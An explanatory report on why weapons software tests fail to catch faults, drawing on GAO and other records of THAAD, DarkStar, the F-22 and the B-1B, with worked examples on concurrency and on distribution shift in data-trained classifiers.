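# Recurring causes of weapons software test failures and how they transfer to AI

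## How weapons are tested and what counts as a test failure

Military test and evaluation checks whether a weapon does what its buyers need before troops have to rely on it. Testing means running the weapon, or a part of it, under known conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation means working out what the results imply. Most large weapons now depend on software to find targets, steer, exchange data and warn their crews, and many have passed their tests, or skipped some, and then failed with ordinary users or in combat. The causes repeat across decades and very different machines. Managers assumed nothing would go wrong when they set schedules, factories started production before the tests were over, and testers left out the jamming and decoys that an enemy would use. Armed forces are now buying weapons in which the behaviour of some software comes from data instead of written rules,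 which makes the older record worth studying in some detail.

### From components to combat conditions

The US Department of Defense divides testing into two kinds. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its technical specification. Contractors, laboratories and engineers in the services carry it out for the program office, the military office responsible for the weapon's development, purchase, cost and schedule. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary military users operate the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. A separate test organisation in each service runs the trial and judges the result.

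The clearest account of how the stages should build on each other is in GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000). GAO, the audit agency of Congress, studied four weapon programs and five companies, among them Boeing and Intel. The companies tracked what they knew about a product through three levels of maturity:

1. The components work, each on its own.
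2. The components work together as a system in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory.
3. The whole system works in a realistic setting.

Boeing's 777 airliner is GAO's best example. Boeing tried out new technologies before it launched the program and dropped those that were not ready, including an aluminium-lithium material. It then linked more than 60 laboratories, so that real avionics, electrical systems and cockpit controls ran together under simulated flight conditions for about 2,000 test hours. Flight tests still turned up new problems, but few of them. The weapon programs tended to try for all three levels at once, late in development. An untested seeker and untested software then fly together on an untested booster, and when the flight goes wrong the engineers have one wreck and a long list of suspects. (GAO picked the companies for their good records, so the comparison is a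 guide to good practice and no measure of how common it is in industry.)

Weapons also tend to do better in developmental testing than in operational testing. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) includes a comparison of 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004, some of which met their reliability requirement in developmental testing and then missed it in operational testing. The panel thought four features of developmental testing probably explained the difference: the operators were highly trained, they often knew the sequence of events beforehand, some functions were only simulated, and nobody played the enemy or used countermeasures such as jamming, decoys or camouflage. The Council's earlier *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) reports that the average time to first failure in operational tests was typically a quarter to a half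 of that in developmental tests. At that ratio, a radar that averaged 200 hours before its first failure with the developer's crew would average 50 to 100 with soldiers.

Operational tests also miss some problems. They are short, so they reveal little about wear and ageing, and they cover only the scenarios that the planners chose. Testers call a test threat-representative when its targets, tactics and jamming resemble those of the expected enemy, and many operational tests don't meet that standard.

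### The verdict and the production decision

Before testing ends, a weapon enters low-rate initial production, a limited run that supplies units for the operational test and lets the factory increase its output gradually. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete and the Pentagon's independent test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has reported on it to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Modelling or simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The contractor's staff may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

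The director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) contains the most recent official definitions of both words. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the weapon can carry out its missions against opposition. It is judged by how the unit performs, so a radar that works perfectly is not effective if its crew cannot follow the display. Suitability is the degree to which the weapon can be kept in satisfactory use in the field. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, the human interface and interoperability, which is the ability of separately built systems to exchange data and act on it correctly together. A weapon can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the early 1990s, the Army's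 Apache helicopter had a reputation as an effective weapon but was difficult and costly to support.

The statute requires the director to report, but the department may still put a weapon into full production after an unfavourable report. The 2006 National Research Council panel noted that the Pentagon had rarely ended a critical program on test results alone.

The most important decision often comes even earlier, at the start of low-rate production. GAO's *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* (1994) reported that a program could begin low-rate production before any operational testing, and that in many cases doing so amounted to the full-rate decision. Plans for the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, called for 810 missiles over two years of low-rate production, but it lasted six years and produced more than 4,100. This overlap of development and testing with production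 is usually called concurrency.

The Pentagon accepted much of the factual account but doubted that the problem was so large. It objected that mandatory tests before production, or fixed caps on low-rate numbers, would stretch out production or stop it. The objection has some merit, since an idle production line costs money, and GAO itself was willing to exempt ships, satellites and a few other slow and expensive programs. But it doesn't answer GAO's main point that a buyer who already owns thousands of missiles has few options left when the operational test results arrive. The AMRAAM figures are more than thirty years old, but the law still places the checkpoint at the end of low-rate production.

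A growing share of weapons does not follow this sequence. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets programs bypass many of the usual steps to reach the field sooner. In February 2026 the test office had only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which drew on a GAO audit. The classic sequence is still the right one to learn first, because nearly all the well-documented failures happened in programs that followed it or skipped parts of it.

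### Three events that people call a test failure

The phrase "test failure" covers at least three different events, and they call for different remedies.

When a missile misses its target and engineers learn why, the test has succeeded, even if the miss is a setback for the program. GAO found that the chemical company DuPont had changed its definition of a failed test from one in which a product fell short of expectations to one that produced no useful information. Weapon programs have had reasons to keep the older definition. Officials used test results as scorecards when deciding on the next round of funding, so managers benefited from putting off hard tests. The 2006 National Research Council panel came to a similar view, and thought that both contractors and the Pentagon apparently designed their tests around situations in which a system would do well.

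A test can also miss a fault, leaving users to find it later. The Navy's SLAM-ER land-attack missile looked excellent in its early flights but failed in more than half of its operational test firings. Skipping the test also leaves faults undiscovered. In 1993 the Army signed a five-year production contract for about 6,700 cargo trailers without first testing the design, and later found that the trailers damaged the trucks that towed them.

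In other cases, testers find a fault, or have good reason to suspect one, and someone with more authority goes ahead anyway. After the first flight of DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, testers raised concerns about its stability. Managers overrode them to keep to the schedule, and the aircraft crashed on its second flight. A more realistic test would not have helped much, because the testers already knew about the problem but could not stop the flight.

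An overruled tester is not always right, though. One program manager told GAO that testers had insisted on testing against requirements the customer had since backed away from, because the regulations supported the testers. GAO called such tests "hollow testing", which meets the requirement to test but adds no knowledge. So a recorded disagreement between testers and managers is hard to judge without knowing what the testers found.

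### Why software is harder to test than hardware

Engineers test a structure at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between. A steel bracket that holds 100 kilograms and 120 kilograms, for example, will also hold 110. Software that passes tests on some inputs may still fail on inputs between them, because one wrong line can give correct outputs for a million inputs and a wrong output for the next. Every copy of the software contains that line, so every copy has the fault.

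Intel's first Pentium processor had a fault of this discrete kind in logic built into the chip. The fault affected one of the higher mathematical functions so rarely that Intel at first judged it insignificant for the general public. Intel eventually replaced more than a million processors at a cost of about $500 million. Its officials told GAO that the fault reached customers partly because testing had stopped too early.

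Testers can rarely check every case. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a machine that checked a billion of them each second would need about 585 years. Weapons software is even harder to test because its output also depends on its internal state, such as the tracks it is following, the mode the crew has selected, and the messages it has received. A system with *n* independent on-off settings has 2^*n* states, so thirty settings already give more than a billion. Testers therefore have to pick a sample of cases by guessing where the faults are likely to be.

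Fixing a fault in software produces a different program, so strictly speaking the earlier test results apply only to the old one. Keeping track of versions is also a problem. GAO found that laboratory tests for the THAAD missile defence program ran the hardware with the wrong software configuration. A Department of Defense instruction now requires testers to review data they have already accepted in case later hardware or software changes have undermined it. The same instruction describes a special route for software programs, which must deliver new capabilities at least once a year and preferably more often. Frequent releases let developers fix faults quickly, but they also mean that test results go out of date sooner.

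### Functions learned from data

A learned function is a part of a system whose behaviour developers have fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. For example, to build a classifier that labels vehicles in aerial photographs as "tank" or "truck", developers collect 10,000 photographs and people label each one. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels largely agree with the human ones on 8,000 of the photographs, the training data. The developers hold back the other 2,000 as a test set because a classifier can in effect memorise the photographs it trained on, so only its score on unseen ones is evidence of how it will do with new ones. The human labels serve as the test oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is correct.

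Suppose the classifier gets 1,900 of the 2,000 right, or 95 per cent. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2000), about half a percentage point, so the true accuracy probably lies within one point of 95. But this is the accuracy on photographs gathered in the same way as the test set. Call that source of photographs *P*, and call what the classifier meets in use *Q*. The test estimates

A_P = Pr[ f(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

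where *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The user needs A_Q, the same probability with photographs drawn from *Q*. A difference between *P* and *Q* is a distribution shift. More test photographs from *P* will sharpen the estimate of A_P and do nothing to close the distance between A_P and A_Q.

Some shifts are obvious, as when all 10,000 photographs show a desert in summer and the unit then deploys to snow, or the enemy drapes nets over its tanks. A change in the proportion of tanks to trucks is less obvious. Suppose half the vehicles in the test set were tanks, and the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time on both tanks and trucks. In the field, only one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. Among 10,000 vehicles, the classifier will correctly flag 95 of the 100 tanks and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 trucks. About five in six of its "tank" labels are now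 wrong, although it is as accurate on each type of vehicle as it was in the test.

A test-set score is evidence for the first level of maturity on GAO's scale, because it measures one component, working alone, on data that its developers chose. The long-standing gap between developmental and operational test results is arguably also a case of distribution shift, since developmental tests use expert crews and scripted events with no enemy, and those conditions differ from war.

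### Gaps in the record

Most of the public evidence on weapons testing is American, because the United States has published the most test records. The shortage of evidence from other countries does not mean they test better. Failures also produce more records than successes. A crash leads to an investigation board and perhaps a congressional hearing, while a weapon that works gets a few lines in an annual report. GAO listed more than 20 weapons whose problems were found late in development, but gave no matching list of weapons without such problems. This evidence is therefore useful for learning how faults get past testing, but poor for estimating how often they do.

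The record has also become harder to consult recently. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the end of August that the test office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. Two members of Congress replied in a letter that the reports were all unclassified (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO, an advocacy group that monitors the US government, found that the annual reports were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, but no links led to them. It has put its own copies online.

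## THAAD and DarkStar: schedules that assumed success

The US Army began developing THAAD (Theater High Altitude Area Defense) in 1992. It is a truck-mounted system whose interceptors destroy incoming ballistic missiles by colliding with them. According to GAO, the Army planned to have an initial version in just under 5 years for $2.5 billion, but needed more than 8 years and $4.2 billion. The Pentagon started DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, in 1994. It planned to spend 2 years and $106 million on the drone, but spent 4 years 9 months and $212 million before cancelling it.

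THAAD and DarkStar went wrong through roughly the same sequence of events. Officials fixed a delivery date before engineers knew how hard the work was. Managers cut ground tests and instruments to meet the date, and overruled the testers who objected. The faults then appeared in flight, where they were expensive and hard to trace.

### THAAD's early prototype

The Army wanted a THAAD prototype that soldiers could use in an emergency while engineers finished the full system. GAO's *Missile Defense* (1999) gives the fullest account of how this affected the program. Army officials said the Pentagon had accepted an ambitious flight schedule, with less ground testing, because it urgently needed better missile defences. The plan included 40 prototype interceptors, and GAO had warned in July 1996 that the Army would commit the money for them well before tests could show what the system could do.

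Several major parts of THAAD were unproven, including the radar, the launcher and the seeker, which is the sensor that finds and tracks the target. The program settled for a less capable seeker because it already existed, but that one turned out to be immature too. The seeker's developer had no money for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real hardware runs with its software against a simulated flight, so its engineers built a test article from parts scavenged around the factory. Nobody ran the complete missile on the ground under the heat and vibration of flight. Program officials admitted to GAO that they had taken many shortcuts and expected to fill the gaps in their knowledge during flight tests.

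The THAAD program had also made its flight tests less informative. The designers enclosed the missile in a canister, which left nowhere to attach measuring equipment. The test staff said the program manager had left out the normal test instruments because they would weigh too much. The staff objected to this and to the loss of the ground tests, but the managers overruled them.

THAAD flight tests began in April 1995. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* (1999), and its last column shows the days since the previous flight.

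| Flight | Date | Result | Cause of the problem | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 April 1995 | Success | | |
| 2 | 31 July 1995 | Partial success | Booster flare | 101 |
| 3 | 13 October 1995 | Qualified success | Minor technical problems | 74 |
| 4 | 13 December 1995 | Missed target | Avionics software | 61 |
| 5 | 22 March 1996 | Missed target | Booster separation | 100 |
| 6 | 15 July 1996 | Missed target | Sensor and signal processor overload | 115 |
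| 7 | 6 March 1997 | Missed target | Steering thruster system | 234 |
| 8 | 12 May 1998 | Missed target | Booster | 432 |
| 9 | 30 March 1999 | Missed target | Steering thruster system | 322 |
| 10 | 10 June 1999 | Hit target | | 72 |
| 11 | 2 August 1999 | Hit target | | 53 |

GAO counts flights 2 to 9 as eight failures in a row, which is more failures than the table shows. By either count, THAAD missed in its first six attempts to hit a target.

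GAO found that fairly standard pre-flight tests could have revealed the faulty software logic that made flight 4 fail. It traced the failure of flight 6 to contamination in the seeker, which qualification tests of that subsystem should have caught. The overload listed in the table was presumably the symptom of that contamination.

The Army had planned only 30 days between each of the last seven flights, in which engineers would have had to diagnose any failure, fix it and test the fix. The real gaps were much longer, but in July 1996 an independent panel still found that the program was flying again before it fully understood the previous flight's problems. Nearly every flight also carried a different version of the seeker, so engineers could not easily separate an old fault from the effects of the latest change. On flight 9 the missile's telemetry stopped after about a minute, and investigators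 could identify only a likely cause. One contractor told GAO that the failures had helped, because the delays gave a new seeker time to mature.

### How much of it was the schedule?

Poor quality control also contributed to the failures. GAO found that manufacturing defects had caused most of them, with debris inside components in some cases and a short circuit in another. The test office named poor quality control as a major factor in four of the first five missed intercepts, and a software error as the cause of the other. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, had cut its quality assurance staff by two thirds between September 1992 and July 1995. An Army audit found 11 areas of non-compliance in February 1994, and auditors found that the problems remained in August 1996. The contract gave the company little financial reason to fix them quickly, because it covered costs and paid a fixed fee however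 the missile performed. The Army had seen no need for a performance incentive because it rated the technical risk as low.

A factory that ships dirty seekers will cause failures on any schedule, but ground testing can catch the faults before launch. The contractor's chief engineer thought that more of it would have caught at least some of them. The later flights support this view. After the miss in May 1998, the Army gave the contractor about ten months to retest the existing components. The next flight missed and the two after it hit. Everything in those missiles except the seeker dated from 1996 or earlier, before the factory had improved its quality control, so the retesting probably explains much of the improvement. Three flights are too few to be sure, and the Army had also added financial penalties to the contract at the same time.

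In February 1998, after four missed intercepts, a panel of 16 civilian and retired military experts reported on the flight tests of THAAD and similar interceptors. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, led the panel. It said that aggressive schedules and a tendency to trivialise the causes of failures had led to a "rush to failure". According to Government Executive's *Rush to Failure* (1998), the panel found the faults in subsystems "usually considered to be low risk". Hurried managers are most tempted to skip tests of those parts. The panel also complained of a "fundamental misunderstanding of the purpose of developmental testing", in a passage that Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted.

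Spring (1998), in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure*, replied for the Heritage Foundation that the urgency came from a real missile threat, not from politics. That may be true, but the panel argued that haste had delayed the weapons, and a real threat makes that delay more serious.

The Pentagon then shortened the test program again, cancelling the remaining flights after two hits even though it had planned to require three before moving THAAD to its next phase. Flight tests resumed only in 2005 and have mostly succeeded since, according to Defense One's *Why Do US Hypersonic Missile Tests Keep Failing?*. The first operational battery, originally due in 1996, appeared in 2008. The interceptor was also redesigned during that time, so the longer schedule alone doesn't fully explain the improvement. The article compares THAAD with the Air Force's ARRW hypersonic missile, which failed three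 tests in 2021, including a third in which it never left the bomber's wing.

### DarkStar's second flight

DarkStar belonged to a class of projects meant to show quickly whether mature technology would be useful to commanders. The contractor used many off-the-shelf parts and cited them as a reason to skip subsystem tests. To save money, managers decided against building an "iron bird", a ground replica of the aircraft's hydraulic and mechanical systems. But the aircraft's shape was new, and its designers had too little aerodynamic data to simulate its behaviour well.

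DarkStar's first flight, on 29 March 1996, lasted 20 minutes. Just before lift-off the aircraft "wheelbarrowed" for about 100 yards, with too much weight on its nose wheel. Engineers could not explain this and recommended delaying the second flight. In *Innovative Development*, a study for the research institute RAND, Drezner and Leonard (2002) found that the program managers backed the engineers, but more senior people at Lockheed Martin and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, overruled them all. GAO's simpler account is that program managers overruled testers.

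The team changed the flight-control software and the take-off technique before trying again, according to Flight International. On 22 April DarkStar pitched up, stalled and crashed moments after leaving the runway. The Pentagon traced the crash to deficient modelling and simulation. Data from the first flight had already disagreed with the model's predictions, so any simulator check of the new software would have relied on a model that was in doubt. Drezner, Sommer and Leonard (1999), in *Innovative Management in the DARPA High Altitude Endurance Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Program*, blamed the crash on poor judgement about the risks, which continued even after the discrepancy was known.

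An independent review later in 1996 concluded that the simulation now matched the data from both flights and that software testing had improved significantly, according to a notice on the Federation of American Scientists website. The second aircraft first flew in June 1998, 26 months after the crash. It made five flights totalling six hours before the program ended in early 1999, and it never carried its sensors. Program officials told GAO that the later versions showed promise, but Drezner and Leonard expected performance well below the goals and noted that some flight problems were still unexplained. The Pentagon had doubled the budget, finding the extra money only after the crash, without learning whether DarkStar would be useful.

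### The F-22 test plan

Planners can build the same optimism into a schedule before anyone cuts a test. For the F-22 fighter, officials assumed that ground and taxi tests would reveal no hardware or software problems, one aircraft would always be available to fly, and every flight would be productive. They also assumed an avionics software error rate of 15 per cent, although the rate in earlier programs had been 100 per cent for the B-2 bomber and 60 per cent for the C-17 transport.

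GAO does not define this rate. If it means the share of test work that engineers have to repeat, the schedule for 100 hours of avionics tests would allow 115 hours. The work would take 160 hours at the C-17's rate, 39 per cent more than scheduled, and 200 hours at the B-2's rate, 74 per cent more.

If each of the four assumptions independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A schedule like this is called success-oriented because it leaves little or no time for failures and repairs.

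The Air Force also did not fully follow an independent team's advice to add two avionics test facilities for finding software faults on the ground. It merged one into an existing facility and never built the other. It had planned 1,400 hours of flight testing before manufacture of operational aircraft began, but completed only 200. By mid-2000, no test flights had covered the advanced avionics.

### Why a manager might prefer not to know

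GAO attributed these choices mainly to incentives. Sponsors win approval for a new weapon by promising better performance than its rivals at a price that fits the budget. Estimates are still uncertain at that stage, so sponsors can lower them to fit. Even after approval, the program has to compete for money in every budget cycle, and a bad test result gives critics an argument for cutting it. Without a valid result, sponsors can still quote the performance they predict, so a manager can be better off not knowing about a problem.

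Suppose a manager thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a ground test will reveal a serious fault, and that finding one would create a 50 per cent chance of losing next year's funding. Running the test then carries a 20 per cent risk of losing the funding, while skipping it carries no immediate risk. If the fault would cost $5 million to fix now and $50 million after a failed flight, skipping the test costs the taxpayer an expected $18 million (0.4 × $45 million), ignoring the price of the test, but that cost falls in a later budget.

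Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief when GAO wrote its report, had written in a 1995 book that defence tests served as a "final exam", so programs put them off and found their flaws late.

Testers have their own incentives, and an uninformative test can suit them as well as the manager, who gets a completed test to show. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 1999 that some testers were reluctant to join programs early because they feared losing their independence. By staying out, they lost influence over the test plan.

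The DarkStar evidence fits this account only in part. Its program managers wanted to delay the second flight, but their superiors and the contractor pressed them to keep to the schedule. Drezner and Leonard found that Lockheed Martin's managers pursued an aggressive schedule partly to show that the Skunk Works, their advanced projects division, was still the best in the world. Concern for prestige, like concern about funding, can evidently lead managers to pursue aggressive schedules.

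The same Pentagon office also managed Global Hawk, a larger conventional drone, under similar special rules. After DarkStar crashed, the office insisted that Global Hawk's flight-control software be fully demonstrated in a laboratory before the first flight, which came 14 months late. The office's director also kept nearly all important visitors away that day because, as Drezner and colleagues explained, a test is easier to cancel when nobody has come to watch it. Global Hawk went on to fly 737 hours in 63 flights, though it also had accidents and the program lost one aircraft. The office became more careful without any change in how Congress funded it, which suggests that managers have more freedom than a strict reading of GAO's argument allows.

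### Boeing, Intel and the Pentagon's objection

The commercial companies in GAO's report had learned from their own failures. When Boeing delivered its 747-400 airliner to United Airlines in 1990, it had to assign 300 engineers to problems that testing had missed. On the 777, it finished 90 per cent of the engineering drawings about 14 months before flight testing. Earlier programs had reached that point only when flight testing began. Boeing also set a date by which each function of each component had to be ready for testing. If a flight control unit was due to demonstrate seven functions but could demonstrate only four, everyone could see that the test would be less useful and that three functions were still unproven. Changes, errors and rework fell by more than 60 per cent.

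After the Pentium flaw, Intel more than tripled its validation staff and let those staff, instead of the designers, decide whether a design was ready to be made into a chip. It estimated that it now found 95 per cent of bugs before making a prototype. For the Pentium Pro, it reported correcting 99.7 per cent of bugs before release, though that figure excludes any bugs nobody found. More than 600 outside users then tried the chip for five months and found no new bugs.

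Comparing each company with its own past partly answers the objection that GAO picked companies with good records. But both companies started from an unusually bad experience, and the next product might have gone better anyway. Market pressure had also existed all along, yet Boeing still delivered the 747-400 late and Intel still sold a flawed chip. The companies changed after paying for their own mistakes. Intel paid to replace its flawed processors, while THAAD's original contract left all the financial risk with the government.

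The companies also had products that were easier to simulate. Boeing officials said their laboratory depended on a large amount of data from earlier airliners, and DarkStar's designers had nothing comparable for their new shape. But a novel design needs more time, and DarkStar had less. Boeing was also an equal partner in DarkStar, so the same company appears on both sides of GAO's comparison. Different parts of Boeing may have done the work, but the overlap favours GAO's view that the customer's demands mattered more than the contractor's skill.

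The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations: that managers and testers should plan tests around levels of maturity, and that programs should not leave the early levels to the final system tests. It rejected the third, which would have barred programs from scheduling a major test in the same budget year as a major funding decision. Officials said this would delay weapons, raise costs and risk losing contractors' engineers during the wait. They offered instead to ensure adequate time between a test and the decision. GAO replied that it had never meant to add a year's delay, and changed the recommendation to require that a weapon demonstrate a set level of maturity before major approvals. It still doubted that the Pentagon's offer would change the incentives, because the department normally has to request money for a step, such as starting production, well before the key tests.

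## The B-1B bomber and the evidence on concurrency

The US government approved production of the B-1B, a long-range nuclear bomber, about three years before its developmental testing was due to end. The factories delivered all 100 aircraft on time and nearly on budget, but the electronics for jamming Soviet radars fell well short of their specification. Many critics blamed concurrency, the overlap of development and testing with production. The B-1B's history mostly supports them, but the statistics on other weapons are less clear. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared 14 weapons and found a modest link between concurrency and rising cost, and almost none between concurrency and delay.

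### A fixed date and a fixed price

President Carter cancelled the bomber's predecessor, the B-1A, in 1977, when three had been built and a fourth was nearly complete. By 1980 military planners feared that better Soviet missiles and air defences would leave the United States exposed from about 1985, and Congress passed a law requiring a new bomber by 1987. President Reagan chose the B-1B in 1981. Congress limited its cost to $20.5 billion in 1981 prices, and Reagan had to promise in writing that the program would meet the deadline and the cost limit.

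In *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program*, written for RAND, Bodilly (1993) traced much of the later trouble to this agreement. One estimate had put the price at $27 billion, and officials moved spare parts and support equipment out of the program's budget to lower that figure. The Air Force also took on integrating the work of four main contractors, which it had seldom done before.

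The Pentagon rated the B-1B's technical risk as low. About 80 per cent of the airframe was to be the same as the B-1A's, and the B-1A had flown for almost 1,900 hours. Those hours were good evidence about the structure and engines but almost none about the defensive avionics, the ALQ-161A, which had not been ready for testing when Carter cancelled the B-1A. The system had to detect radar signals, work out which were threats, and choose and transmit countermeasures, against many radars at once. For the B-1B it also had to cover an extra band of radar frequencies and warn of missiles coming from behind. It grew from 88 electronic boxes to about 120.

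AIL, which developed the system, signed its development and production contracts both in May 1982. It had built jammers before but had little experience making them in large numbers. The Air Force planned to start flight-testing the avionics in July 1984, by which time work would have begun on more than 18 bombers.

### Testing one version and building another

AIL was still designing the system while its factory was building it. In *The B-1B Aircraft Program*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Conahan (1987) explained that AIL stopped design work when a batch was due to start production, built the batch to the latest version of each component, and then resumed designing until the next batch was due. The batches therefore differed from one another, and the test aircraft carried further changes and fixes. A good result on a test aircraft was weak evidence about the bombers already at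 their bases, and a failure might involve a component that AIL had since replaced. In August 1986 the Air Force froze one version to find out exactly what that version could do.

The Air Force declared the B-1B operational a month later. Its test organisation had just reported that the bomber would have limited effectiveness in navigation, terrain following, handling and defence. Software in the terrain-following radar, which was meant to let the aircraft fly close to the ground at night, was reacting to hills that did not exist. The offensive and defensive electronics interfered with each other. The built-in diagnostic system produced around 80 false alarms per flight, down from nearly 120.

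The Air Force extended the tests by 32 months, to February 1989, although the last bomber was due in April 1988. The new schedule was optimistic too. The planners assumed that the program would complete 75 per cent of its scheduled tests, up from 62 per cent so far, and they left no time to fix a major fault and retest.

Tests between March and June 1988, as the last bomber left the factory, revealed the most serious fault. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989) reported that the receiver and processor meant to recognise enemy radar signals had a basic design flaw, and that new software could bring only limited improvement. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (1989), Brigadier General Noah Loy, who directed the purchase of Air Force electronic combat systems, traced the flaw to the basic receiver, which engineers had designed between 1974 and 1978. In 1981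 the Air Force demanded much greater sensitivity and added a new computer, new software and new jamming techniques. It assumed the old receiver was sound, although nobody had fully developed or tested its design. On GAO's scale of maturity, the program was building complete systems around a component that had not passed the first level.

Managers can be tempted to accept an immature weapon because they expect to update its software later. An update can reach a whole fleet fairly cheaply, but it cannot recover a signal that the receiver never picked up. The same limit applies to learned software that developers update continually.

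### The price of repair

In February 1987 the Air Force expected to spend about $400 million to make the defensive system meet its full specification. By December 1988 the estimate was about $1 billion, or roughly $10 million for each of the 97 bombers that had not crashed. About half was for improving the existing system and half for adding a separate warning receiver. The work would correct the flaw only as far as the design allowed. A second Budget Office study from 1988, which Bodilly cited, estimated that the options for improving the B-1B would cost between about $1 billion and nearly $3 billion. These sums were small compared with the $31 billion the Air Force had already spent on the fleet.

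The Pentagon objected that the most effective countermeasure had worked in the 1988 tests. GAO replied that the Air Force had completed only 5 per cent of the system's flight tests, and that the countermeasure had several limitations, whose details were classified.

The repair then stalled. The Air Force had wanted the system to handle the 50 most important threats, but by 1991 it had settled for the 11 most likely to destroy a B-1B. In March 1991 it ran out of money to produce the modified equipment. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1991) reported that 13 aircraft would have no defensive avionics because the Air Force had taken their equipment to test the repair. Congress had also not funded the separate receiver, which would now cost at least $489 million. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1992) advised against installing the modifications, which would make the bomber only slightly more likely to survive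 than it was with its existing equipment.

### How far concurrency was to blame

Conahan called the high degree of concurrency a major contributor to all the bomber's problems. Bodilly thought concurrency caused harm only when combined with immature technology and managers who had no room to respond. The date, the price and the number of aircraft were all fixed, so the program office could compromise only on performance. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held a review every two weeks, but testified that he asked only whether the program was on time and within budget. Cost and schedule are poor warning signs in a concurrent program, because a technical fault may not affect either until the factory has built many aircraft.

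The engines allow a rough check on Bodilly's view, since they went into production on the same compressed schedule. General Electric had already tested them extensively on the B-1A. It accepted a firm fixed price for most of the production run and gave a seven-year warranty, while the other three main contractors gave six months. The company evidently saw less risk in its part of the aircraft. Even so, ice damaged some of the engines, and engine problems grounded the fleet twice while the Air Force was testing the repaired avionics.

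Jammers were also hard to build on any schedule. The Pentagon requested designs for the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer, intended for fighters, in 1978. It was only approaching low-rate production in 1989, and by then the threat had changed enough to expose the jammer's shortcomings. But haste made some projects worse. GAO found in 1987 that the Air Force had started producing a new radar warning receiver before testing it, and that the receiver performed worse in later tests than the one it was due to replace.

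Concurrency probably did not create the flaw in the B-1B's receiver, which dated from the 1970s. But because of concurrency, the Air Force had already bought 100 of the receivers when the flaw was found.

### A measure of concurrency

The Pentagon had no standard measure of concurrency in 1988. Glass used the share of initial operational testing, counted in time, that a program left until after the approval of production:

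C = (t₂ − t_P) / (t₂ − t₁) × 100

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of initial operational testing, and t_P is the date the Pentagon approves low-rate production. If testing takes 24 months and approval comes 6 months in, the program scores 18/24 × 100 = 75. The B-1B would score the maximum of 100, because the Air Force signed a production contract in January 1982 and planned to start operational testing in April 1983.

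Glass compared this score with cost growth and delay. Cost growth is the current unit cost as a percentage of the planned unit cost, adjusted for inflation and changes in the number bought, so 200 means the cost doubled. Delay is how late the first unit was ready, as a percentage of the time originally planned to reach that point from the start of full-scale development.

| Weapon | Concurrency | Delay (% of planned time) | Unit cost (% of plan) |
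|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon missile | 100 | 69 | 228 |
| Patriot missile | 83 | 24 | 256 |
| CH-47 helicopter | 67 | 22 | 141 |
| Copperhead shell | 67 | 84 | 527 |
| Bradley fighting vehicle | 55 | 120 | 389 |
| Maverick missile (infrared) | 50 | 100 | 249 |
| UH-60 helicopter | 50 | 1 | 232 |
| M1 tank | 39 | 6 | 176 |
| Phalanx gun | 33 | 126 | 118 |
| Hellfire missile | 32 | 47 | 172 |
| Stinger missile | 25 | 69 | 300 |
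| SH-60 helicopter | 19 | 0 | 174 |
| CH-53 helicopter | 0 | 139 | 133 |
| F/A-18 aircraft | 0 | 38 | 185 |

The four weapons with high concurrency, from Harpoon to Copperhead, average 288 per cent of their planned unit cost. The five in the middle average 233 per cent, and the five with low concurrency, from Hellfire down, average 193 per cent. This steady rise with concurrency depends on Copperhead, a guided artillery shell. Without it, the high group averages (228 + 256 + 141) / 3 = 208 per cent, which is lower than the middle group and only 15 points above the low one.

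Across all 14 weapons, the correlation between concurrency and cost growth is 0.38, so concurrency accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance in cost growth. Leaving out Copperhead lowers the correlation only to 0.33, so the link does not depend entirely on that shell. But 14 weapons are too few to measure the correlation well. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.76, which is consistent with either no correlation or a strong one.

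Glass reported a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay, which explains only about 1 per cent of the variance. The figures in the table give −0.12, meaning that the more concurrent programs slipped slightly less, but a correlation so close to zero is no evidence either way. In 1977, a Defense Science Board review of 62 programs dating back to 1940 had similarly found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board did not publish detailed data, so Glass could not compare the two sets of programs.

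### What the figures leave out

The armed forces eventually fielded all 14 weapons, so the sample contains no cancelled ones. It omits the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, for example, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after buying 146. Officials cancel sequential programs too, but usually after buying fewer weapons. Leaving out cancellations therefore probably makes concurrency look safer than it is.

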